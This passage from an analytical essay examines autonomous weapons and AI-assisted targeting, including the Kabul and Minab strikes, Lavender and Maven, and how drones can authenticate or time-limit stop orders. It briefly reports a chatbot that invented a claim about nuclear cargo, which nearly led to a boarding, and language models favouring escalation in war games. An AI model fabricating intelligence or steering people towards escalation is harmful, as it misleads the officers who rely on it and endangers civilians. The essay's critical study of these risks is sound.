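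Wood concedes the point about lookouts and phones, and adds that people who carry supplies to combat units or lay improvised bombs can also be taking a direct part in hostilities and be hard to detect. Trabucco and Heller quote the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who complains that the law has no definition of a civilian that anyone could translate into machine code. They also quote Marco Sassòli, a more optimistic legal scholar, who accepts that it may be particularly difficult to automate the recognition of signs that someone belongs to an armed group or is taking part in the fighting.

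### Waiting for a hostile act

Wood proposes that the weapon treat everyone without a uniform as a civilian until they do something visibly violent. The software then has to determine whether a person is armed and whether they are using their weapon in a way that makes them a target, for example by pointing it at friendly troops. Wood thinks object recognition can do both, and that a weapon following this rule is unlikely to attack anyone the law protects.

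The rule is designed to allow some misses. It spares all three men on the roofs, the woman delivering ammunition in a shopping bag, and fighters who are asleep. It probably also spares the man burying a bomb, because he is holding a spade. An enemy who works out the rule can give these jobs to unarmed people, which puts the patrol on the road in more danger. An army might accept these misses from a weapon guarding a gate, which can hold its fire until it is shot at, but less readily from one sent out to hunt fighters.

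The rule would still produce some false alarms. A shopkeeper who fires at looters is defending his shop, not helping one side of the war, and a photographer with a long lens can seem to be aiming at soldiers. The software must also judge where a barrel is pointing, which is harder than detecting the barrel. But the rule removes the most dangerous errors, such as killing someone for having a rifle or a hoe, and it is the best of the simple rules for places where fighters look like everyone else. A machine can also hold its fire longer than a soldier can, as long as nobody's life depends on the machine firing first.

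### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the city's airport. At a briefing on the mistaken strike, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, said the Americans had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, many of which mentioned a white Corolla (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Just before nine on the morning of the strike, a white Corolla arrived at a compound they were watching.

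US forces followed the car for eight hours with as many as six drones. They saw the men in it collect a bag and, in the afternoon, people load the boot with what the forces took to be explosives. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. Reporters later established that he was taking containers of water to his family, according to Michigan Public (2021).

The Air Force's inspector general blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, but found no violation of law. The bag was a computer bag, and the airport bomber had also used one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. The team believed that the compound was clear of civilians, but a careful study of the video shows signs of a child there two minutes before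 the launch.

On the published evidence, people made this mistake while watching video, and nothing public shows that AI played any part. McKenzie said that the team picked the car because of its visit to the compound, and the inspector general's findings concern people's inferences and communication. The American military had relevant software at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI Algorithms Deployed in Kill Chain Target Recognition* reports that the Air Force first used automated target recognition in a live operation that year, but the Air Force did not say which one. Fox News describes an AI tool for predicting insurgent attacks, which ran in Afghanistan until the day after the strike. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* raises the possibility that software matched the loading of the car to a car-bomb pattern, but says this is impossible to know.

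Better object recognition would not have prevented the Kabul strike. A perfect detector would have reported that men were putting containers into a car, which fitted both an innocent explanation and a hostile one. The long surveillance may even have made a mistake more likely. If one in ten of an innocent driver's errands looks suspicious, and the errands are independent, a team that watches twenty of them has an 88% chance of seeing at least one suspicious errand. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes how ordinary Ahmadi's errands were: he drove a very common car, handed over a bag and filled water bottles in a place with water shortages.

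The strike is a warning to both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Hours of human surveillance did not save the family. But a machine trained on examples of car bombs might also have learned to treat containers as a sign of a bomb, and it would have applied that rule to every family fetching water.

### Red crosses and other emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark protected medical staff and facilities under the Geneva Conventions, and deliberately attacking people or objects that display them is a war crime. Software can learn to recognise these bold, standard symbols much more easily than it can learn to infer why a man is on a roof.

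It is uncertain whether targeting software has learned to recognise protective emblems. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* states that emblems "appear to be absent" from military training sets, or that models treat them as background, and that tests therefore do not check for them. It also states that the US Department of Defense has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The claim about requirements is firmer, since requirements are often public. The claim about training data is an inference, because the article cites no dataset or test result and armed forces keep most of their datasets and results secret. The research detectors that Shuvo, Liezenga and their colleagues tested had no label for emblems, but those were not fielded weapons.

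The article proposes a pass/fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. This test seems sensible and easy to run, but passing it in daylight would not be enough. According to CNA, an American research organisation, modern battlefield sensors are attuned to infrared, where a coloured symbol is less likely to show up. CNA suggests using AI to look for the emblems and alert operators who may have missed them.

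Many aid organisations use their own logos instead, so there are a great many to recognise. A marking also does not help if the attacker fails to see it or does not act on it. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen. An enemy could also misuse an emblem, for example by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes an emblem that machines could detect at several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to make misuse harder. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that such proposals demand too much technology for wide adoption soon, and recommends starting with existing symbols. Emblems help only the people who carry them. Ordinary civilians such as farmers have none, so software must not learn to treat the lack of an emblem as a sign that someone is a combatant.

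### The mop and the rifle

A defender of autonomous weapons can accept all of this and still argue that the alternative may be worse. In Wood's command-centre example, a drone mistakes mops for rifles and kills three to five civilians, but the alternative is a bomb that kills everyone in the building. Wood also supposes that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths, and that the bomb might damage an office block next door where a few dozen people work. In Wood's view, the attacker has a duty to choose the drone unless there is an overriding military reason to save it for another mission.

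One objection is that the drone, unlike the bomb, picks out the cleaner as a target. Wood replies by asking who broke the law, and when. Wood argues that the attacker cannot have broken it at launch, because the attacker aimed the drone at a command centre, and if a poor ability to distinguish made the launch unlawful, the bomb would be worse. The attacker cannot have broken it when the drone shoots the cleaner either, because the attacker does nothing then and has the same intention as someone dropping the bomb. The drone cannot have broken it, because it is not an agent. The legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska also puts the responsibility on people, arguing in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* that the state always remains responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon's use.

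No civilian in the building is worse off with the drone than with the bomb, so a cleaner who knew about both weapons would choose the drone, even though being killed for holding a mop might be insulting. Wood notes that some scholars and the International Criminal Court would say that even the bomb breaches the principle of distinction when civilians are certain to die, but rejects this view because it would reward armies for taking human shields.

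However, the example supports critics more than Wood allows. The drone recognises combat dress very reliably, and Wood expects it to find every soldier in the building that way. The separate rule about weapons therefore adds only cleaners and secretaries to the total. An attacker who has to minimise civilian harm should switch that rule off, if the software allows it, and send a drone that attacks only people in uniform. Wood could reply that a few soldiers may have taken their jackets off, but the attacker should then weigh those few against three to five civilian lives.

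Unlike a bomb, a drone that shoots people one at a time gives those inside time to surrender, and some soldiers will probably raise their hands after the first shots. If the drone goes on to kill every soldier, as expected, it will kill those who are surrendering too. Wood says a weapon like this needs some way to recognise people who are out of the fight, but the example does not include one.

### Frightened soldiers and patient machines

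The example compares a drone with a bomb, but armies also use drones in place of soldiers. Ronald Arkin, whose standard for surrender Sparrow discussed, argues that machines could be better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Trabucco and Heller set out his reasons. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire and gather information even if that gets it destroyed, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It feels no hatred, hunger or exhaustion. It should eventually have better sensors than human eyes, and it does not share people's tendency to discard information that contradicts their expectations.

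There is good evidence that soldiers mistake civilians for combatants. In Afghanistan, American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass in an area where insurgents had attacked before. The women and girls were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them, so the soldiers took them for men. The soldiers also mistook their metal sickles for guns and opened fire, killing one and wounding four. In an experiment that Trabucco and Heller cite, people holding a gun were more likely to see a gun in somebody else's hand.

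Trabucco and Heller write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war. The figure presumably covers only casualties caused by American or allied forces, since the United Nations attributed most civilian casualties there to insurgents. Trabucco and Heller also report that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War. This share shows that soldiers often misidentify vehicles in battle, but it is so high partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few American vehicles.

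None of this shows that machines do better. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody had systematically compared the two, and they call for research that compares them task by task. One of the few direct comparisons favoured humans. In tests whose results became public in 2024, analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Project Maven's software. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain. Maven has had time to improve since. The tests also measured object recognition, which the software should be best at, and the analysts were not under fire, so the results do not show how Maven would compare with a frightened soldier.

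Trabucco and Heller also go too far when they say that a machine will not assume a vehicle is military just because it expects to find the enemy. A network trained mostly on pictures of military trucks acquires something very like that expectation. Machines also make strange mistakes of their own, and Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, describe experiments in which slight changes to an image made a classifier label a turtle as a rifle.

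Another weakness of the argument from fear is that it supports remote control as much as autonomy. A pilot steering a drone by video is also out of danger and can wait. The team behind the Kabul strike was in Qatar, and its members feared for the people at the airport rather than for themselves, but they still misidentified the target. Removing personal danger probably helps, but it does not stop people from seeing what they expect to see.

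Software may do more good as a check on people than as a replacement for them. CNA suggests that it could warn operators when they have lost a suspect vehicle and begun following a civilian one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes tools from the data company Palantir that search the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and signs of civilians. David Deptula, a retired American general, told the magazine that he finds such tools very useful but would not use them in a war with China, where he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day.

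## Civilians on computer-generated target lists

An army that expects thousands of targets a day cannot watch each one from the air for hours, so it selects many of them from databases. Software can classify a man as a fighter from his phone records, or a building as a military site from an old intelligence file, before anyone looks at either. If the classification is wrong, the strike can kill civilians even when every later step works as intended.

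### How a civilian gets onto a list

Suppose a man repairs mobile phones in a city where an army collects data on everyone's calls and movements. Some of his customers are fighters. He has never helped them fight, so he is a civilian. He could still become a target in six steps:

1. **Input data.** The army gathers call records, chat-group memberships, addresses and phone locations. The repairman's records show calls to several fighters and a different handset every few days, because he tests his customers' phones.
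2. **Score.** Software compares his records with those of known fighters, who also call each other and change phones often. He gets a high score.
3. **Cut-off.** An officer chooses the score above which the army treats someone as a suspected fighter. A lower cut-off catches more fighters, but also more people like him.
4. **List.** Everyone above the cut-off goes onto a list, which may not show the reasons for each score.
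5. **Review.** An analyst checks his entry. If the analyst has only the same phone records, they will confirm that he does call fighters.
6. **Strike.** The army finds him by locating his phone. If he has sold it, the strike may kill someone who was never on the list.

The software has not malfunctioned at any point, because the repairman's records really do resemble a fighter's.

Software that scores a whole population is also harder to train than a tank detector, because nobody can label most of a city's residents as fighters or civilians the way people label pictures of tanks. One solution is positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers give the software records of known fighters and unlabelled records of everyone else, including civilians and undiscovered fighters. The software then learns what sets the known fighters apart.

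In the simplest version, the score s estimates the probability that someone with these records is already known to the army as a fighter. The probability p that the person is a fighter at all is then

p = s / c,

where c is the share of all fighters whom the army already knows. If the repairman scores 0.2 and the army knows a quarter of the fighters, p is 0.8. If it knows half of them, p is only 0.4. The army cannot measure c without counting the fighters it has not found. The formula also assumes that the known fighters are a random sample of all fighters, which is unlikely, since an army mostly discovers those who are careless with their phones or hold public positions.

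An army that is running out of targets will be tempted to lower the cut-off score for its list, which can add more civilians than the average error rate suggests. If 95% of the 10,000 highest-scoring people are fighters, but only 70% of the next 10,000 are, lowering the cut-off to include both groups raises the number of civilians on the list from 500 to 3,500. The full list is still 82.5% correct, but 30% of the people added are civilians.

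### Lavender

The best-known system of this kind is Israel's Lavender, which Abraham (2024) described in *‘Lavender’* six months into the war in Gaza. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published the investigation, and +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). GZERO Media cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 people marked as potential targets and reports that the system was known to have a 10% error rate.

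According to the investigation quoted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the list, without requiring them to check why the software had marked someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and spent about "20 seconds" on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

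Checking that each target is male removes women from the list, but not men who were listed by mistake. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake and a fifth of those were women, the check would still leave 2,960 wrongly listed men, including the phone repairman.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 entries in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly three weeks for a hundred analysts. A long list therefore does not by itself force an army to review it so quickly. It is more likely that reviewers lack time before each strike, or have too little other intelligence worth reading.

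Israel disputes this account. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called the supposed system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and complies with the IDF's additional restrictions.

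Human Rights Watch (2024) found evidence that is hard to reconcile with the first part of this denial. In a February 2023 talk, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said that Israel had first used it in Gaza in 2021. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, and Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. A 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, described a similar "target machine". Its possible grounds for suspicion included being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

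The IDF's account of its directives may still be true, since an army can require independent checks that hurried officers skip. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the IDF's systems. There is good evidence that Israel had a tool for scoring people, but the claims about how officers used it depend much more on the investigation's sources.

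### What a "10% error rate" can mean

A 10% error rate could mean three things. In the reading that best fits the reports, 10% of the people on the list, about 3,700, should not be there. It could also mean that the software wrongly marks 10% of all civilians, but Gaza had about two million residents, so that would be nearly 200,000 people, far more than the whole list. Or it could mean that the software misses 10% of militants, which would not measure the danger to civilians.

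Anyone counting the errors must also decide who counts as a militant. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual lets American forces attack members of an organised armed group at any time. The ICRC would count only members whose continuing role is to fight. A looser definition could include clerks, police officers or political supporters. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to such groups. It warns that similarly broad definitions in a tool's training data could put more civilians at risk.

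Suppose the software learned from a list of militants that included police officers who never fought. It would then mark more police officers, and a checker using the same definition of a militant would count each one as correct. If a fifth of the 33,300 people classed correctly under that definition were civilians under the law of war, that would be 6,660 people. Together with the 3,700 acknowledged errors, they would make up 28% of the list, but the reported error rate would still be 10%.

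The definition could also be too narrow. If the checkers counted only members of Hamas as correct, they would have recorded a fighter from another armed group as an error even though he was a lawful target. The 10% figure therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of civilians. It is also unclear what evidence the checkers used. If they relied on the same intelligence as the software, they would have recorded some of its mistakes as correct.

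### Phones, homes and missing civilians

A strike aimed at a correctly listed person can still kill the wrong people. Another Israeli tool, called "Where's Daddy?", uses phone tracking to alert operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but not how it works. The organisation argues that phone location is too imprecise to show that someone is in a specific place, especially in a war, when people often change numbers or devices.

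Even if the phone's owner is at home and is a militant, his family may be there too. If the officers know the family is inside, those relatives are not victims of misclassification. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites a New York Times investigation which found that Israel raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike from 10 to 20, and allowed more than 100 in some cases. Gaza's death toll therefore cannot measure Lavender's accuracy, because an army with a perfect list and a high limit on acceptable deaths could still kill many civilians.

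Phone data can also miss civilians altogether. To monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza, the Israeli military tracked more than a million phones and coloured a map of 620 blocks by how many people had left. Israeli officers told journalists they used the information to decide what actions and weapons were allowed in each area. But Israel had cut the power lines into Gaza, and a family whose phones have run out of battery looks the same on the map as a family that has left. Human Rights Watch warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that an area contains few or no civilians.

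Israel also uses software to list buildings. Its system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), reportedly produces several kinds of target, including tunnels and the homes of suspected militants. According to analysts quoted in the Israeli press, it also lists civilian structures that Israel attacks to make residents pressure Hamas. Better data would not prevent these attacks, because the people choosing the targets already know the structures are civilian.

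### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 157 to at least 175. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Middle East Eye reported that a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, the same figure Iran's foreign ministry gave. The highest figure comes from *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), written less than two months after the strike.

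President Trump at first blamed Iran. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in May the head of US Central Command told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and that in June Trump said "nobody did that on purpose". By late October the Pentagon had not published its investigation. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold it until after the November midterm elections.

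The public therefore knows the findings mainly through officials who spoke to reporters. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on such interviews. The officials described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much trust in the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that Palantir built for the Pentagon.

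American databases had listed the compound for years as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. But walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its record, and the analyst's note never reached the commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

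People fed the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it is unclear why. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for further checks. The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for this site.

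Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. Those teams had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the Americans had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this lapse "went beyond mere negligence". Lotz and Torpey report that the mission called the crime an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes the mission as describing it as making a civilian object the object of an attack. American officials did not reply to the mission's request for information, so it probably had little direct evidence of what the people who approved the strike knew.

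### Blaming AI, data or commanders

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argues that blaming AI for Minab would be a mistake. Crootof instead blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets and the decision to dismantle its programme for reducing civilian harm, for which it had hired about 166 people. American forces had made disastrous mistakes without such software, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Palantir also blames the inputs, telling Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an interest in this conclusion, but the known facts about the record largely support it.

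Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that Maven made the old problem of faulty intelligence more dangerous by turning it into a strike faster than people could check it. They think some friction in the process is useful because it gives people room for doubt and legal judgement.

A simple model shows how software can do this without misclassifying anything. Let N be the number of targets attacked in a day, s the share whose records wrongly describe a civilian site as military, and c the share of those errors that people catch. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

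N × s × (1 − c).

Suppose 1% of the records are wrong. An army that attacks 100 targets a day and catches 90% of the errors will make one wrongful attack every ten days. If software lets it attack 1,000 targets a day, but people catch only half of the errors because they are rushed, it will make five wrongful attacks a day. That is a fiftyfold increase, although the records are no worse.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real values for Iran. It is also doubtful that slower work would have saved the school. Reviewers had years to correct the record and did not. Woodcock and Dorsey themselves cite a former military intelligence analyst who said in a documentary that staff had repeatedly warned their superiors about neglected records. Internal rules required a review of developed targets every three to five years, but the analyst said this work was far behind. An army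 that knows its reviews are behind has good reason to check each entry again before attacking.

On the present evidence, Crootof is right about where the error came from and who should have caught it. Maven seems to have added speed and given some users the false impression that it had already checked the records. Better software might have prevented the strike. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target, which has reportedly caught some anomalies. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps, a check that would probably have flagged this school.

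### Maven and language models in 2026

Maven has grown from video analysis into a platform that supports the whole process from finding a target to attacking it. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) argues that this growth has blurred the line between helping people decide and deciding for them.

The platform also includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These can read intelligence reports, answer questions about them and rank possible targets by priority. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Maven incorporated Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey write that American forces used language models in Iran to identify and prioritise targets.

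Published figures for their output differ widely:

| Source | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| The Decoder | Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day |
| Shoker and Dorsey | AI systems generated about 1,000 targets a day; US forces struck more than 13,000 in 38 days |
| Woodcock and Dorsey | US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok; the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 an hour |
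| Lieber Institute | Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 an hour |

At 1,000 an hour, the system would have produced more targets in a day than American forces struck in the first 38 days, so the hourly figure is more likely to be a goal or a peak capacity than a normal rate. "Generating" a target could mean that a model infers from raw intelligence that an unknown building is a command post, or only that it sorts entries people put into a database years ago. Sorting is easier, but as Minab shows, an old entry can be just as deadly. The published accounts do not establish whether a language model had any part in selecting the school.

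Language models can also introduce errors that were not in the data. In an incident reported in September 2026, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. According to Gizmodo, American forces nearly boarded the ship. Unlike an outdated record, which can be checked against the place it describes, an invented claim may have no record behind it. That should make it easy to catch, but only if someone asks for the source.

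According to Crootof, Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for use with autonomous weapons. Crootof treats the statement as strong evidence because companies rarely play down what their products can do. But the warning was about weapons that act without human approval, so it does not cover a model that ranks targets for an officer, even if the officer approves whatever the model ranks first.

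### Testing whether language models respect the law of war

The Pentagon says that its civilian protection centre developed a layer of information about civilians for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. In an Army exercise, these reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97%. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time does not make the results accurate. A quick but wrong confirmation that the Minab compound was a military base would also have counted as time saved.

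The tests that AI companies run before selling a model do not fill this gap. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the companies largely set their own safety standards, and they do not include international law or support for military decisions among the subjects that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell. Most tests also use fixed questions under controlled conditions. A model might correctly explain in such a test that attacking a school is forbidden, then rank a school near the top of a target list because its record lists it as a "naval facility". The test would measure the model's knowledge of the law without checking whether it looks for reasons to doubt the record.

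War games come closer to the real task, because the model has to recommend actions as a crisis develops. Crootof notes that language models in such games have tended to favour actions that escalate the conflict. That is a reason for concern about their advice, but it doesn't show whether they would target civilians, since a model could recommend a larger war against purely military targets or a small strike on a hospital.

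Shoker and Dorsey want armies to test the whole system: the model, the data, the screen that displays the model's advice, and the officers who have to act on it under time pressure. A model that misses one planted school in 100 might be acceptable if officers catch nine out of ten of its mistakes, since only one school in 1,000 would then be approved as a target. If officers approve everything the model recommends, the rate is one in 100. A test of the model alone would not show this difference.

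## How a weapon can tell a genuine stop order from an enemy's trick

Article 57 requires an officer who notices a mistake while the weapon is in the air to cancel the attack. The officer can do this only if a stop order reaches the weapon and the weapon obeys it. But the enemy also wants the weapon to stop, and may be able to send it radio messages.

### Four cases

The radio message telling the drone over the farmland to fly home may be genuine or forged. The drone could also have lost its radio link and received nothing, or picked up an open demand from enemy soldiers to leave them alone. Stopping and carrying on have different consequences in each case:

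| What the drone receives | If it stops | If it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine order from its own side | The officer has corrected the mistake | It may kill people whom the officer has already recognised as protected |
| A forged order from the enemy | The enemy has disarmed it, and troops who relied on it may die | It continues the mission its own side intended |
| Nothing, because of link loss | The enemy can disarm it by jamming | Any stop order sent in the meantime has no effect |
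| An open demand from the enemy | The enemy can disarm it just by asking | It may well be acting lawfully, but it could be ignoring a surrender |

The arithmetic behind the firing threshold also applies to a stop order that nobody can verify. Let g be the probability that the order is genuine, Ci the cost of ignoring a genuine order and Co the cost of obeying a forged one. Obeying is the less costly choice when

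g > Co / (Ci + Co).

If ignoring a genuine order is nine times as bad as obeying a forged one, the drone should obey whenever g is above 0.1. That threshold is low, but g depends on what the enemy does. Suppose the drone's own side sends one stop order in every ten missions. Once the enemy learns that the drone obeys unverified orders, it will send a forged one on every mission. With ten forged orders for each genuine one, g will be 1/11, or about 0.09, and by this rule the drone should ignore them all. An army therefore needs a way to tell genuine orders from forged ones.

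The law does little to discourage forgery. Military Wiki, an online encyclopedia, lists fake orders in the enemy commander's name among lawful ruses. O'Brien (2001), a US Navy lawyer, concluded in *Information Operations and the Law of Perfidy* that an army may use the enemy's codes and passwords to help its own operations.

Faking a ceasefire is more serious than forging a message that sends a drone home. The Pentagon's lawyers wrote in 1999 that faking a video of an enemy leader announcing a ceasefire would be a war crime. O'Brien considered the law more flexible, but still described a false ceasefire report as perfidy if its purpose was to kill, injure or capture the enemy. Sending a drone home does not by itself kill, injure or capture anyone.

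An open demand from the enemy to stop attacking has no legal force, but the enemy can also send information that matters over the same radio channel. Enemy soldiers might report that a building is full of wounded people, or say that they are surrendering, as Wood says aircrews can do by radio. A receiver that accepts messages only from its own side would discard the surrender along with the forged orders. The drone's owner therefore has to handle the two differently. The drone can safely ignore an order it cannot verify, but it should pass a surrender message to a person, or hold fire on the people who sent it, even though it cannot verify that either. This leaves it open to the false surrenders that Sparrow described.

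### How authentication works

Authentication is the usual way to separate genuine orders from forged ones. In the simplest version, the drone and its control station share a secret key, a long random number that someone loads into both before launch. A stop order then goes through these steps:

1. The station writes the order, including the drone's identity number and a counter that goes up by one with every message.
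2. It puts the message and the key through a fixed calculation, which produces a short code called a tag. It sends the message and the tag, but not the key.
3. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the result differs from the tag, either the sender did not have the key or something changed the message on the way, and the drone rejects it.
4. The drone checks that the counter is higher than in the last message it accepted. This prevents an enemy from recording a genuine order to fly home and sending it again the next day.

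If the method is sound, a sender without the key can only guess the tag. With a 64-bit tag, each guess has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of being right. Keeping the contents of the order secret also requires encryption.

A time stamp can replace the counter. The drone might reject any message more than ten seconds old, but this requires its clock to agree with the station's. If the drone's clock is a minute fast, every genuine order will seem a minute old and the drone will reject it.

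Anyone who extracts a shared key from a captured drone can send orders to every other drone that uses it. Digital signatures avoid this by using two related keys. Headquarters keeps a private key for creating signatures, and each drone carries only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. An enemy who captures a drone therefore still cannot issue orders.

These methods work only if the cryptography behind them is secure. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer American post-quantum standards. The statement does not mention weapons, but a weapon built to last decades may still be in use after its original cryptography stops being secure, so its owner needs a way to replace that cryptography.

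### What a valid order does not prove

A valid tag or signature proves that the sender had the key, but not that the sender was entitled to give the order. The enemy might have captured a control station with its key still inside, or an officer might have sent the order to another unit's drone. The enemy could also deceive the officer, for example with a false report that friendly troops have entered the area. The officer would then send an authenticated stop order, and no check on board the drone could detect the deception. After a ceasefire or capitulation, it may be unclear who still has the authority to give a stop order.

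But the person who most needs to stop the drone may not have the key. A lieutenant in a trench may be the only one who can see that the enemy soldiers ahead are surrendering. If only the operator can stop the drone, the lieutenant has to reach the operator by radio and be believed. If that takes three minutes and the drone is one minute from its target, the order will come too late.

An army could give many people a key that can stop a drone but cannot make it attack. If a key leaked, the enemy could use it to stop the drone but not to turn it against its owners. But a leak becomes more likely as more people hold keys. If 200 people each have a 0.5% chance of losing their key in a given month, and the losses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one key will go missing. With five holders, the chance is about 2.5%. The army can cancel a lost key, but only if the cancellation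 reaches every drone that accepts that key.

### Permission that runs out

Authentication doesn't help when no message arrives. Silence might mean that headquarters has no new orders, a hill is blocking the signal, the enemy is jamming it, or the command post no longer exists. A weapon that fights until someone tells it to stop keeps fighting in all of these cases. If a stop order is lost, the weapon continues until the link returns or it runs out of targets, ammunition or power.

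The alternative is permission that expires unless the operator renews it. Suppose the drone has permission to attack for 30 minutes, and its station sends an authenticated renewal every five minutes, resetting the clock to 30 minutes. The drone receives a renewal at 14:00, and the link fails at 14:03. At 14:10 an officer learns that the fighters have left the area and families are returning, and sends a stop order that never arrives. The drone's permission still runs out at 14:30, so it can attack for only 20 minutes after the order. It could keep attacking for at most 30 minutes after a stop order, if the link failed and the officer sent the order immediately after a renewal.

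With this arrangement, an officer can also stop the drone by not renewing its permission. Jamming cannot keep the drone fighting, and an enemy would need the key to forge a renewal.

The drawback is that an enemy can disarm the drone by jamming the link for just over 30 minutes, or sometimes just over 25, because the last renewal may be almost five minutes old when the jamming starts. A shorter permission makes the drone easier to disarm but gives it less time to attack if a stop order fails to reach it. If a drone would make two wrongful attacks an hour in an area where families are returning, a 30-minute permission allows an average of up to one after a lost order. A ten-minute permission reduces that to a third of an attack, but the enemy then has to jam the link for only ten minutes.

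Expiring permission is a much better rule for weapons that hunt people than for weapons that defend them. When a drone hunting soldiers stops, the commander usually loses an opportunity to attack. But if jamming stopped a warship's missile defence, the crew could die, and the missiles it shoots at have nobody aboard for a stop order to save.

Militaries often want autonomous weapons because they expect to lose the link. The drones in the reported "Terminator mode" test in Ukraine had no connection, so nobody could have renewed their permission. A time limit set before launch would still have worked, because it needs no message. A small drone's battery also sets a limit, but a half-hour battery leaves plenty of time for a wrongful attack.

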